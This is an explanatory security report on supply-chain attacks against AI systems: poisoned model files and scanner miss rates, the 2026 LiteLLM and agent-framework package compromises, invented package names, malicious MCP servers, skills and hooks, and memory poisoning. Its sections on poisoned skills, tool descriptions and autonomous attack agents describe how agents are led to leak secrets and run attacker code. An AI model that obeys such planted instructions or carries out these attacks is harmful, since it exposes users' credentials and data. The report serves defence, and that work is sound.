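Scanners inspect a file before anyone loads it. Most compare the functions that a pickle file imports against a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. Liu and colleagues explain why neither list works well. Few basic Python functions are dangerous in themselves, but so many functions in other packages call them indirectly that no list of dangerous functions covers them all. A list of safe functions goes out of date whenever a library adds a feature, and the scanner then flags harmless models.

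In 2025 Liu and colleagues found 133 functions that an attacker could use in this way, and 89% of them got past the best of four scanners. They also found 22 routes by which common AI libraries open a pickle file, such as from inside a compressed archive. All the scanners missed 19 of these routes.

Two tests in 2026 produced very different miss rates for the same tools. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious files, mostly examples of known attacks. Pradhan and colleagues built 3,000 malicious models designed to get past scanners. "False alarms" in the table are harmless models that the tool flagged.

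| Tool | Missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms | Missed, Pradhan and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 100% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0% | 94.5% |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | not tested | not tested | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| ModelTracer (runs the model and watches it) | not tested | not tested | 10.6% | 0% |
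| DITTO | 0% | 0.7% | not tested | not tested |

Of the 15,000 checks that Pradhan and colleagues ran, 48.5% failed to detect the attack. PickleScan detected every known attack that it could read but none of the new ones. Fickling flagged almost everything it scanned, so it missed very few attacks.

Both sets of figures depend on which files the researchers included. Qin and colleagues left out files that a scanner couldn't read. ModelScan's 8.4% is seven misses among 83 malicious files, and counting the nine files it couldn't read as misses would raise the rate to about 17%, though a failed scan might deter a careful user from loading the file. Pradhan and colleagues first checked their harmless models against Hugging Face's own scanners, which probably helps explain why PickleScan raised no false alarms.

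Their attacks also need the victim to install something extra, such as a Python package. The most evasive version replaces a standard Python component with a malicious one of the same name. The model file references only a component on the approved list, while the dangerous code is in the package, which model scanners don't check. An uploaded example passed all five of Hugging Face's scanners, and the weights-only loader stopped just 39 of 1,000 such models. Among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, only 31 had the usual file listing packages to install, so a request to install a package should at least make Pellow hesitate.

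Scanners can miss attacks even after they have been published. When Pradhan and colleagues tried 57 of the 2025 attacks that use indirect functions, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none, while Fickling and the weights-only loader caught all 57.

False alarms also make real warnings easier to ignore. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files "unsafe" in a sample of popular repositories. Qin and colleagues inspected the files by hand and found that all of them were harmless.

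Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tries to reduce false alarms by recording how a file would use each suspicious function and asking a language model to judge the purpose. Its accuracy depends on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly harmless demonstrations, and with a small Gemini model it made no mistakes. Relying on a language model also exposes DITTO to prompt injection, since an attacker can put instructions for that model inside the file being scanned. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but a single preliminary test is weak evidence that it would resist others.

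Hosting sites also have to handle strangers' files. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a malicious dataset to exploit its data-processing software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Pinned versions, signatures and isolation

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a repository by its unique identifier. If someone takes over the account name, the pinned version isn't there, so the download fails instead of silently delivering new files. Pinning would also have kept early users of the Mir2k models from getting the template that activated the trojan. It wouldn't have removed the trojan, and it gives no protection if the pinned version was malicious from the start.

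A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. It helps against a name takeover if Pellow has recorded the original publisher's key, because the new owner of the name can't sign with it. But Mir2k could have signed its own files, and an honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned.

Pellow can also limit what malicious code could reach. It could open new models on a machine that holds no passwords or keys, and let its model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. These measures would have left the stealer in the JFrog case with little to take and no way to send it out through Hugging Face.

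## Compromised software packages and release pipelines

Pellow can test a new model on an isolated machine before trusting it. The software around the model is harder to inspect, because it comes from many people and new versions arrive all the time.

A dependency is a package of someone else's code that a program needs in order to run. Pellow's gateway might have dozens, each with dependencies of its own. Python programs get most of this code from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. Unless Pellow specifies a particular version, its installer fetches the newest compatible one.

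Maintainers often publish a package through a release pipeline, a series of automatic steps on a build server. A typical pipeline tests the code, scans it for known vulnerabilities, builds the package and uploads it. PyPI accepts the upload if it comes with a valid credential. For many projects this is a publishing token, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it release a new version. An attacker who wants to reach Pellow can steal the token or take control of the pipeline. In 2026 attackers used both methods against the same project, seven months apart.

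That project is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway of the kind Pellow uses. A gateway holds the provider keys and often runs close to credentials for cloud accounts, databases and code repositories. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes the first attacker as having "compromised one package and got the keys to everything". This is slightly exaggerated, because malicious code can read only what the infected computer lets it read, but that can be a great deal on a developer's laptop or a build server.

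### The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run in their pipelines. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so the intruder may have seen some of the new ones.

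On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also pointed 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub pipelines to malicious code, so projects that used those labels to get an old, safe version got the malicious code instead.

JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner on every run without checking what it had received. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, where the publishing credentials were stored as fixed values. Trivy could therefore read the PyPI token, which it didn't need.

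The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and uploaded 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so anyone who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

Accounts of the last step differ slightly. LiteLLM's *Security Update*, written during the investigation, describes a suspected takeover of a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exposed token followed by the uploads. PyPI is better placed to know because it received the uploads.

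The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file ending in `.pth`. Python looks for such files every time it starts and can run code from them, so the malware ran even on computers where nobody used LiteLLM. This mattered because some popular AI frameworks, including CrewAI and DSPy, install LiteLLM as a dependency.

The malware collected cloud and database credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, and keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also installed a backdoor program (ordinary malware, unlike the backdoors in model weights). Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove the backdoor, and the stolen keys still worked until their owners replaced them.

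A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. Their malware launched a second copy of Python, which started the malware again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, an engineer named McMahon traced the freeze on his machine to the package and published what he had found.

### How long the packages were available

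Dholakia and Jaff say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, and much of the coverage repeated that figure. PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads.

The 119,000 downloads fit the 152-minute figure much better than the 40-minute one. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, which would total only 68,000 in 40 minutes even if every installer fetched the newest version. In 152 minutes it would get about 258,000 installs, and the 119,000 downloads are 46% of that. PyPI estimates from this that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installs take whatever version is newest. The number of infected computers is unknown, because a build server may download the same package many times a day.

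Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, was the first organisation to confirm a breach, which it linked to LiteLLM. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), an update for the SANS security institute, reports that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including source code, video interviews and passport scans. The group reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network.

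In August SOCRadar, a company that monitors criminal markets for stolen data, argued that the LiteLLM packages were only the last stage of the attack. It analysed records on 2,188 organisations whose pipeline files appeared to be among the stolen material. For 2,085 of them (95%), the first record predated 24 March. The earliest came 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build appeared.

The timing is good evidence that the theft started with Trivy. As separate evidence that the Trivy stage did serious harm, SOCRadar cites CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, which has high confidence that attackers got into a European Commission cloud account that way. If SOCRadar is right, Trivy exposed most of these organisations, and they may never have installed the bad LiteLLM versions. That would make SOCRadar's headline about a LiteLLM breach of "2,500+ companies" rather misleading.

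The 95% also depends on what the records contain. They are files from build servers, where Trivy usually runs, so they would tend to miss laptops infected through LiteLLM. They came from confidential sources, and SOCRadar rates only 56% of its identifications of organisations as high-confidence. It describes all of them as potential exposures, with no proof that anyone used the credentials.

### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

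After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes: scans ran in isolation, releases had a separate repository, no long-lived credential could publish to PyPI, and signatures let users check that a Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) was genuine. But LiteLLM later acknowledged that the new pipeline "built, signed and published" malware on 21 October.

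*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to a file that someone at the company accidentally published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and put the key on a list to revoke, but nobody revoked it.

The attacker used the key on 10 October. The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions to that task. With it, the attacker could change every repository, and soon took tokens belonging to two more engineers.

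Next, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a different source. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the new source was "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real address by one hyphen.

LiteLLM normally required a release to be approved from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens for both roles.

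LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. The attacker also replaced the official Docker images, which had been safe in March. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes malware that again ran whenever Python started. It targeted the gateway's own saved credentials as well as login files for AI development tools, and checked every hour for new code to run.

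*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud accounts could use. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

### Microsoft's agent-framework in November

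Less than a month later, somebody published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building agents. According to Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later. Both were gone by 21:30. This malware too used a `.pth` file to run whenever Python started. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that it looked for credentials to Microsoft's Azure cloud and to the build systems Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions.

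Microsoft had not explained how its agent-framework package was hijacked by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). In May, an attacker used a stolen PyPI token to publish three malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft package (SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI*). It would be a guess to assume that the agent-framework package was hijacked the same way.

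| | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
| How the attacker could publish | Stolen publishing token | Control of the release pipeline | Not public by 22 November |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | 1 hour 43 minutes | Under an hour |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 | Probably a few hundred |
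| Ran whenever Python started | 1.82.8 only | Yes | Yes |

The last download figure is an estimate based on the package's usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, or around 240 an hour.

In all three attacks, the malicious code arrived as an apparently normal update under the project's real name, so it would have fooled even a user who checked the name carefully. All three stole credentials, which can include the publishing tokens of whoever installed the package. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use each batch of stolen tokens to poison more packages.

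Both LiteLLM attacks also trace back to a credential that its owner knew had been exposed. Aqua only partly cut off its intruder's access, and LiteLLM forgot about the master key.

Malicious software can cause a serious breach even if it is available only briefly. According to SANS, a malicious extension for a popular code editor was available for roughly 18 minutes in May, which was enough for an intruder to steal about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

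### Package names that coding models invent

An attacker can also get malicious code installed without breaking into any project. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of these invented names and uploads malware under it, the next person or agent to follow the recommendation installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked every package the models named. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. They found 205,474 different invented names.

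An attacker needs invented package names that recur, and many did. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% never came back. An attacker could therefore find names that are likely to recur by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

These rates are a poor guide to current models because they come from tests of older ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama. Newer models probably invent fewer package names, and an agent that looks up a package before installing it will notice if it doesn't exist. But the lookup won't help once an attacker has registered the name. An agent may also install the package without a person reading the name first.

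People do install such packages. In 2024 Bar Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", which is a real command but was not the name of a package. He uploaded an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had included the name in installation instructions.

There is some evidence of criminal use too. In October 2025 Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious JavaScript packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and concluded that the attacker had chosen some of the names because models suggest them. But people may also find these names plausible without a model suggesting them, so we can't tell from the download count how many victims were following a model's advice. This looks like a minor route so far compared with the LiteLLM attacks.

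### Which defences would have worked

The table applies four common defences to the three attacks on established packages.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Would have kept the bad Trivy out of LiteLLM's pipeline and the bad LiteLLM off users' machines | Would have protected users, but not LiteLLM | Would have protected users |
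| Three-day delay before updating | Would have protected LiteLLM's users | Would have protected users | Would have protected users |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have prevented the theft of a usable token | Already in place, and did not help | Unknown |
| Provenance records | Would have exposed the uploads to anyone who checked | The real pipeline made and signed the release | Unknown |

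Pinning a package works much like pinning a model. A lock file lists the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones, with a fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint is important because a version label can later point to different files, as happened with Trivy's GitHub add-on. In October, the Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to malware for a while, and only users who had requested an image by its fingerprint or by an older version number could be sure of avoiding it.

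A delay before installing new releases can protect someone who happens to upgrade at the wrong moment, which pinning can't do. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore anything published in the last three days. That would have excluded all five malicious versions in the table, since each was gone within three hours. For a firm like Pellow, this may be the one of the four measures that gives the most protection for the effort, because it takes one line of configuration and doesn't depend on how the attacker got in.

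The three-day delay helps only if somebody else finds the malware in that time. In March, it was found only because of a lucky bug. In October, a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the bad release within half an hour, which suggests that close monitoring of new packages can work without luck. Malware that stayed inactive for a week might still get through. The delay would also do little against invented package names, because an attacker can register one and wait out the three days.

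A delay also holds back security fixes. PyPI therefore recommends pairing it with a scanner that flags urgent updates, and some update tools already let security fixes through immediately. Waiting may be getting riskier. LiteLLM warns that AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack on people who haven't installed it. It now gives fixes for its worst flaws to users of a private registry before publishing them.

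Short-lived credentials guard against the theft of publishing tokens. With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, a project registers its pipeline, which then gets a new temporary credential for each release. Had LiteLLM used this in March, the malicious scanner would have had no permanent PyPI token to copy. It might still have been able to request a temporary one if it ran in the same environment as the publishing step, so LiteLLM was right to separate the two as well.

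But in October the attacker didn't need a publishing token, because the pipeline fetched the attacker's code and published it with the pipeline's own valid credential. Short-lived credentials make the pipeline a more attractive target, because the pipeline becomes the only way to publish.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which pipeline built a package and from what source. It would have helped in March, when the uploads bypassed the normal pipeline, and in the durabletask attack, where the source repository had no releases matching the malicious versions. But the record only helps if someone checks it, and most people who install a package don't.

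The record for the October release would have named the right pipeline. It could have revealed the attack only if it also stated where the pipeline had fetched the code and someone had noticed the extra hyphen. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key. That gives attackers one less thing to steal, but it wouldn't have stopped this attacker either.

Using fewer dependencies would also help. When attackers poisoned the Mistral AI package in May, LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects directly to Mistral's service and never installs that package.

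The maintainers could most easily have stopped the October attack in May, by revoking one key. Even without that, a GitHub token that could only propose changes would have prevented the attacker from altering the release pipeline. Requiring approval from the device in the office might have slowed the attacker, but Wang concedes that the owner's token could have removed that requirement too.

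## Malicious tools, connectors and skills for agents

A connector, or MCP server, is a program that offers an agent tools such as "send an email" or "look up an order". A skill adds instructions for the agent to follow. Both are also third-party software, and attackers can poison them in much the same way as they poisoned LiteLLM. Unlike with ordinary packages, the agent reads part of them, so an attacker can use code, text or both.

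### From a listing to an update

Suppose Pellow wants its assistant to send email through a new connector.

| Step | What normally happens | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | An employee or the agent searches a public list | The name, the publisher's details, the apparent popularity |
| Description | The model reads what each tool does and how to call it | False claims, or orders to the model |
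| Installation | The agent program downloads the connector and starts it | The code, the packages it pulls in, the setup instructions |
| Call | The assistant passes on the recipient and the message | Where else the message goes |
| Result | The model reads the tool's reply | False facts, or new orders |
| Update | A new version replaces the old one | Any of the above, after Pellow has approved the tool |

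Instructions planted in a tool's results are ordinary prompt injection. Besides planting instructions, attackers mostly put hostile code in the connector, publish a harmless version and make it malicious later, or write a name or description that gets agents to choose their tool. They can also combine these methods.

Getting an MCP server listed on a marketplace is easy. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers. Some entries pointed to expired domains, which anyone could buy, as with the image datasets.

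### Hostile code in a connector

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two MCP servers on GitHub that were advertised as letting agents check a user's points on two crypto exchanges. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the servers fetched malware about 18 seconds after the agent program started them. The malware included a credential stealer and a clipboard hijacker, which swaps a copied wallet address for the attacker's.

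Many agent programs ask the user to approve each tool call, but that didn't help here because the malware launched before the first call, as The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) also reported. The model played no part in the attack. The hijacker's wallets had taken in about $49,900 since February, but it's unclear how much of that came from the two MCP servers, because the same operation had 36 repositories.

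Attackers can also exploit flaws in a legitimate connector from an honest publisher. Mittwald, a German web host, offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. According to the company's incident report, summarised in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker used a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. A session token keeps a user signed in, so whoever steals it doesn't need the password.

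A flaw in shared code could affect many more products. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the official Python kit for building MCP software that could let a malicious server redirect the sign-in process and collect the user's credentials. The maintainers fixed it in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

Agents don't always install maintained software, which can leave their users without security fixes. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers they remember from their training data. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports that researchers have verified 253 vulnerabilities affecting 343 tools on 118 MCP servers.

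### Tools that change after approval

A package called postmark-mcp let agents send mail through Postmark, an email service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that the first fifteen versions did only that. Version 1.0.16 added the developer's address as a hidden recipient of every outgoing message. The security company Koi discovered the change in September 2025 and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in the wild.

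Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week, but Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* gives a total of 1,643 before the package was removed, which suggests it was not long established. It dates the package to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the developer spent only two days building trust before releasing the malicious version.

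A much larger case involved skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who cloned the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name in July 2026. The copied skills appeared in the registry on 5 July and were at first identical to the real ones. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that instructed agents to download and run a program. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent the attacker whatever it found.

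The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and directed the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Agent developers often split skills this way so that the model reads only what it needs, but the split also meant that someone who checked only the main file would have found nothing wrong.

By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills, but Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people lost data. The install count is a poor measure of victims because it adds up the installs of several skills that refer to one another, so one user could account for many of them. Some installs also date from before the skills turned malicious, and an install doesn't show that an agent opened the setup guide. The count does show that the skills looked popular. They were on the registry's trending list the day the attacker changed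 them, and again later in July.

The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI, where outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the altered skills stayed up for 22 days. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, so the delay was in noticing them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that removing skills from the registry doesn't remove the copies on users' machines.

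Other registries have had the same problem. On ClawHub, which serves users of the OpenClaw agent, Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (about 12%). By 16 February 2026 it had counted 824 among more than 10,700 (under 8%). Bitdefender estimated the share at about 17% in the platform's first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Snyk (2026) gives a 13% chance that a recently installed skill has a critical security flaw, but that figure could include mistakes as well as attacks.

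### How often agents act on a poisoned skill

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng et al., 2026) tested 1,070 poisoned skills, with the harmful step hidden in example code and configuration templates in each skill's documentation. Coding agents tend to copy such examples into their own code and then run it. When the researchers instead gave explicit instructions to do something harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code never obeyed.

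The headline success rates, 11.6% to 33.5%, include cases where the agent wrote the harmful code but didn't run it. The table shows how often the code ran for the three models tested in two agent programs.

| Model | In Claude Code | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 25.5% |

GPT-5.4 in Codex ran the harmful code 3.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI ran it 4.2% of the time. Some of these rates are too low, because crashes and timeouts counted as failures for the attacker. More than 60% of the tests of MiniMax in OpenHands ended that way. The harmful code ran in 273 of the 380 tests that finished, or 72%.

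In tests by Qu and colleagues, Sonnet ran harmful code more than four times as often in OpenHands as in Claude Code. Claude Code reviews what the agent does, while OpenHands relied on the model's own caution. Qu and colleagues conclude that this difference barely matters for a model with strong safety training, but their results suggest that it does matter. The two programs differ in other ways too, so the extra review may not explain the whole gap.

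A scanner called SkillScan flagged 90.7% of the poisoned skills. Liu, Hu and colleagues' *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026) tested it on skills that contained no code. These skills described the harmful action in ordinary prose as a company rule, such as a duty to report the computer's settings to a monitoring office, and the agent wrote and ran the code itself. Neither SkillScan nor LLM Guard, which looks for suspicious meaning as well as code, flagged any of the original skills.

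Liu and colleagues combined 12 such skills with 50 everyday tasks. The first figure in each cell below is how often the agent sent out all the secrets the attacker wanted, and the second is how often it downloaded and ran the attacker's code.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0% / 39.7% | 43.7% / 5.3% | 77.7% / 46.7% |
| GLM-5 | 56.7% / 52.3% | 37.7% / 2.7% | 63.0% / 22.7% |
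| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.0% / 67.3% | 42.0% / 64.3% | 38.0% / 61.7% |

The researchers see a paradox in which better-aligned models are easier to deceive. The leak results fit that, since GPT-5.4 mini did worst on average, but MiniMax ran the attacker's code about twice as often. MiniMax also often sent the wrong data. Counting those partial leaks, it sent something in about 85% of tests and GPT-5.4 mini in 82%. GPT-5.4 mini may have done worse on leaks simply because it was better at working out what the attacker wanted.

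These rates are much higher than those Qu and colleagues reported, but the skills and models were different, and 12 skills is a small sample. Both experiments started with the poisoned skill already loaded, so they don't measure how many people would install one. Newer models have since been released.

Because these skills are pure text, the attack closely resembles prompt injection. But people install skills for the agent to follow, so the model would have to detect that a genuine instruction was harmful.

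### Hooks that run without the model

A hook is a command that an agent program runs automatically after an event such as the start of a session or a change to a file. Developers use hooks to enforce rules or keep records. The model doesn't select the command, which may never appear in its context.

*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an update adds a hostile hook to a harmless plugin. In the paper's Claude Code example, the program loaded three new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval. The attack had its full intended effect in 77.0% of 1,000 runs across seven agent programs and five models. The success rate ranged from 52.5% in Claude Code to 92.5% in Hermes.

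Changing the model made little difference in three of the seven programs but mattered more in the others, probably because some hooks run only when the model uses a particular tool. Li and colleagues also took the text of 50 attacks that use poisoned tool descriptions and delivered it to the model through hooks. These attacks succeeded 56% of the time, because they still depended on the model acting on the text. When the hook carried out the harmful action directly, the rate was 92%.

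Scanners also did poorly on hooks. The researchers tested three on 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender caught none of the malicious plugins, the code scanner Semgrep caught 19, and a set of rules the researchers wrote for hooks caught 20. All three missed the same 19 malicious plugins, but none flagged a harmless one.

The 77% applies to people who have installed the plugin and received the update. Li and colleagues did not measure how many would.

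### Names and descriptions written to be chosen

An attacker's tool does nothing until an agent picks it. Agents choose tools partly by comparing each tool's description with the task, so the wording can determine which tool they use. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, ToolTweak, in which attackers made agents pick a tool more often by changing its name and the format of its description.

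Li and colleagues wrote plugin names and descriptions to match a wide range of searches. They attribute 16 percentage points of their attack's success rate to this wording, but they calculated that figure rather than measuring it in a real marketplace, so it is still unknown how much the wording helps against real users.

Real attackers have mostly copied names that people already trust. In the fake Paperclip skills, the attacker also described their copy as the only supported way to install the tool and warned agents against using the real package. TechRadar reports that Zenity found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, apparently kept for later attacks.

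This method overlaps with prompt injection when the tool's description contains an instruction, such as "always call this tool first". A false claim, such as "the most accurate order lookup", differs from an instruction because the model has to compare tools' claims to choose between them.

### How well the controls work

Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of an attack on agents with a proposed defence. Researchers had tested only 278 of them, and the defence gave strong protection in 32.

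**Registry review.** A registry that checked each entry only once would have approved both postmark-mcp and the copied Paperclip skills. Registries need to check every update, including any files that the main file refers to. Scanners can do part of this, but the results above suggest that they work much better on code than on prose. Qu and colleagues propose checking each skill with several different models, because only about 1.6% of their poisoned skills got past all three models in Claude Code. They did not report how many harmless skills this would reject.

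As with model files, a signature proves who published a tool, not that the tool is harmless. The postmark-mcp developer published under his real name and could have signed the malicious version, 1.0.16. An automated workflow with short-lived credentials published one of the fake Paperclip packages to PyPI. The visible source code was harmless, but the workflow uploaded a different file. Signatures help against impersonation. If Pellow knew the real Paperclip's key, it could detect that the copy came from someone else.

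**Fixed versions.** Pinning would have protected anyone who installed postmark-mcp or the copied skills before they turned malicious, and it would block hostile hooks that arrive in an update. It doesn't help someone who first installs a tool after it turns malicious. The three-day delay that works well for Python packages would have done little against skills that stayed up for three weeks. Pinning a connector also may not pin everything it loads. Zorz's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that pinned servers silently fetched new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight. Pellow would need to pin those dependencies too, or run a saved copy of the whole connector.

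**Limits on what a tool can reach** work even when nobody has recognised the tool as malicious. The fake Paperclip skills could have stolen little from an isolated machine with no keys on it. Restrictions on network and file access also seem to have made some of the hook attacks less successful. Those meant to give the attacker remote control succeeded only about 42% of the time.

But the limits have to restrict the action that causes the harm. Postmark-mcp needed permission to send email, and it added the hidden copies to the same messages. Blocking every other connection wouldn't have stopped them, so Pellow would need a rule about who can receive its email.

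Qu and colleagues found a similar gap in Codex, which restricts where an agent can write files. A poisoned skill made the agent create a settings file inside the permitted folder, and that file directed the package installer to the attacker's server. The agent never broke the restriction, but later installations could fetch the attacker's packages.

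## Poisoned memory and document stores

Pellow's staff choose which tools and skills to install, but nobody chooses most of what goes into the assistant's memory, because the assistant writes its own notes as it works, partly from emails that strangers send. It also looks things up in a document store, a searchable collection that might hold the shop's policies and help articles. An attacker who gets a false entry into the memory or the document store can influence later answers without changing the model's weights.

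### How an agent saves and finds information

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes a simple cycle in which the agent reads from its memory before each session and updates it afterwards. In some products the model selects what to save, while in others a separate program extracts it from the conversation. Some assistants load every saved note into each new conversation, but a large memory or document store needs a search, usually by similarity.

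An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The search does the same to the question and returns the entries with the highest cosine similarity:

similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Here q is the question's vector and k is an entry's. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the ones in this example have two, which show roughly how much a text is about refunds and how much about delivery. All the vectors below have length 1, so the similarity is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers.

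| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question: "How do I get a refund?" | (0.96, 0.28) | |
| Planted note, only about refunds | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.96 |
| Pellow's real policy on refunds and delivery | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.80 |
| Courier's timetable | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.28 |

If the assistant retrieves one entry, it gets the planted note. If it retrieves two, the model receives both versions and has to choose between them. The score measures how well an entry matches the question, not whether it is true, so an attacker who can guess the question can word a false entry to score higher than the accurate one.

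### From planting to harm

Suppose an attacker emails Pellow a document claiming that trade refunds now go to a new bank account. The attack has four stages:

- Writing: the assistant summarises the document and saves the claim as a note.
- Dormancy: nothing happens, perhaps for weeks.
- Recall: a trade customer asks for a refund, and the search returns the note.
- Action: the assistant sends the money to the attacker's account.

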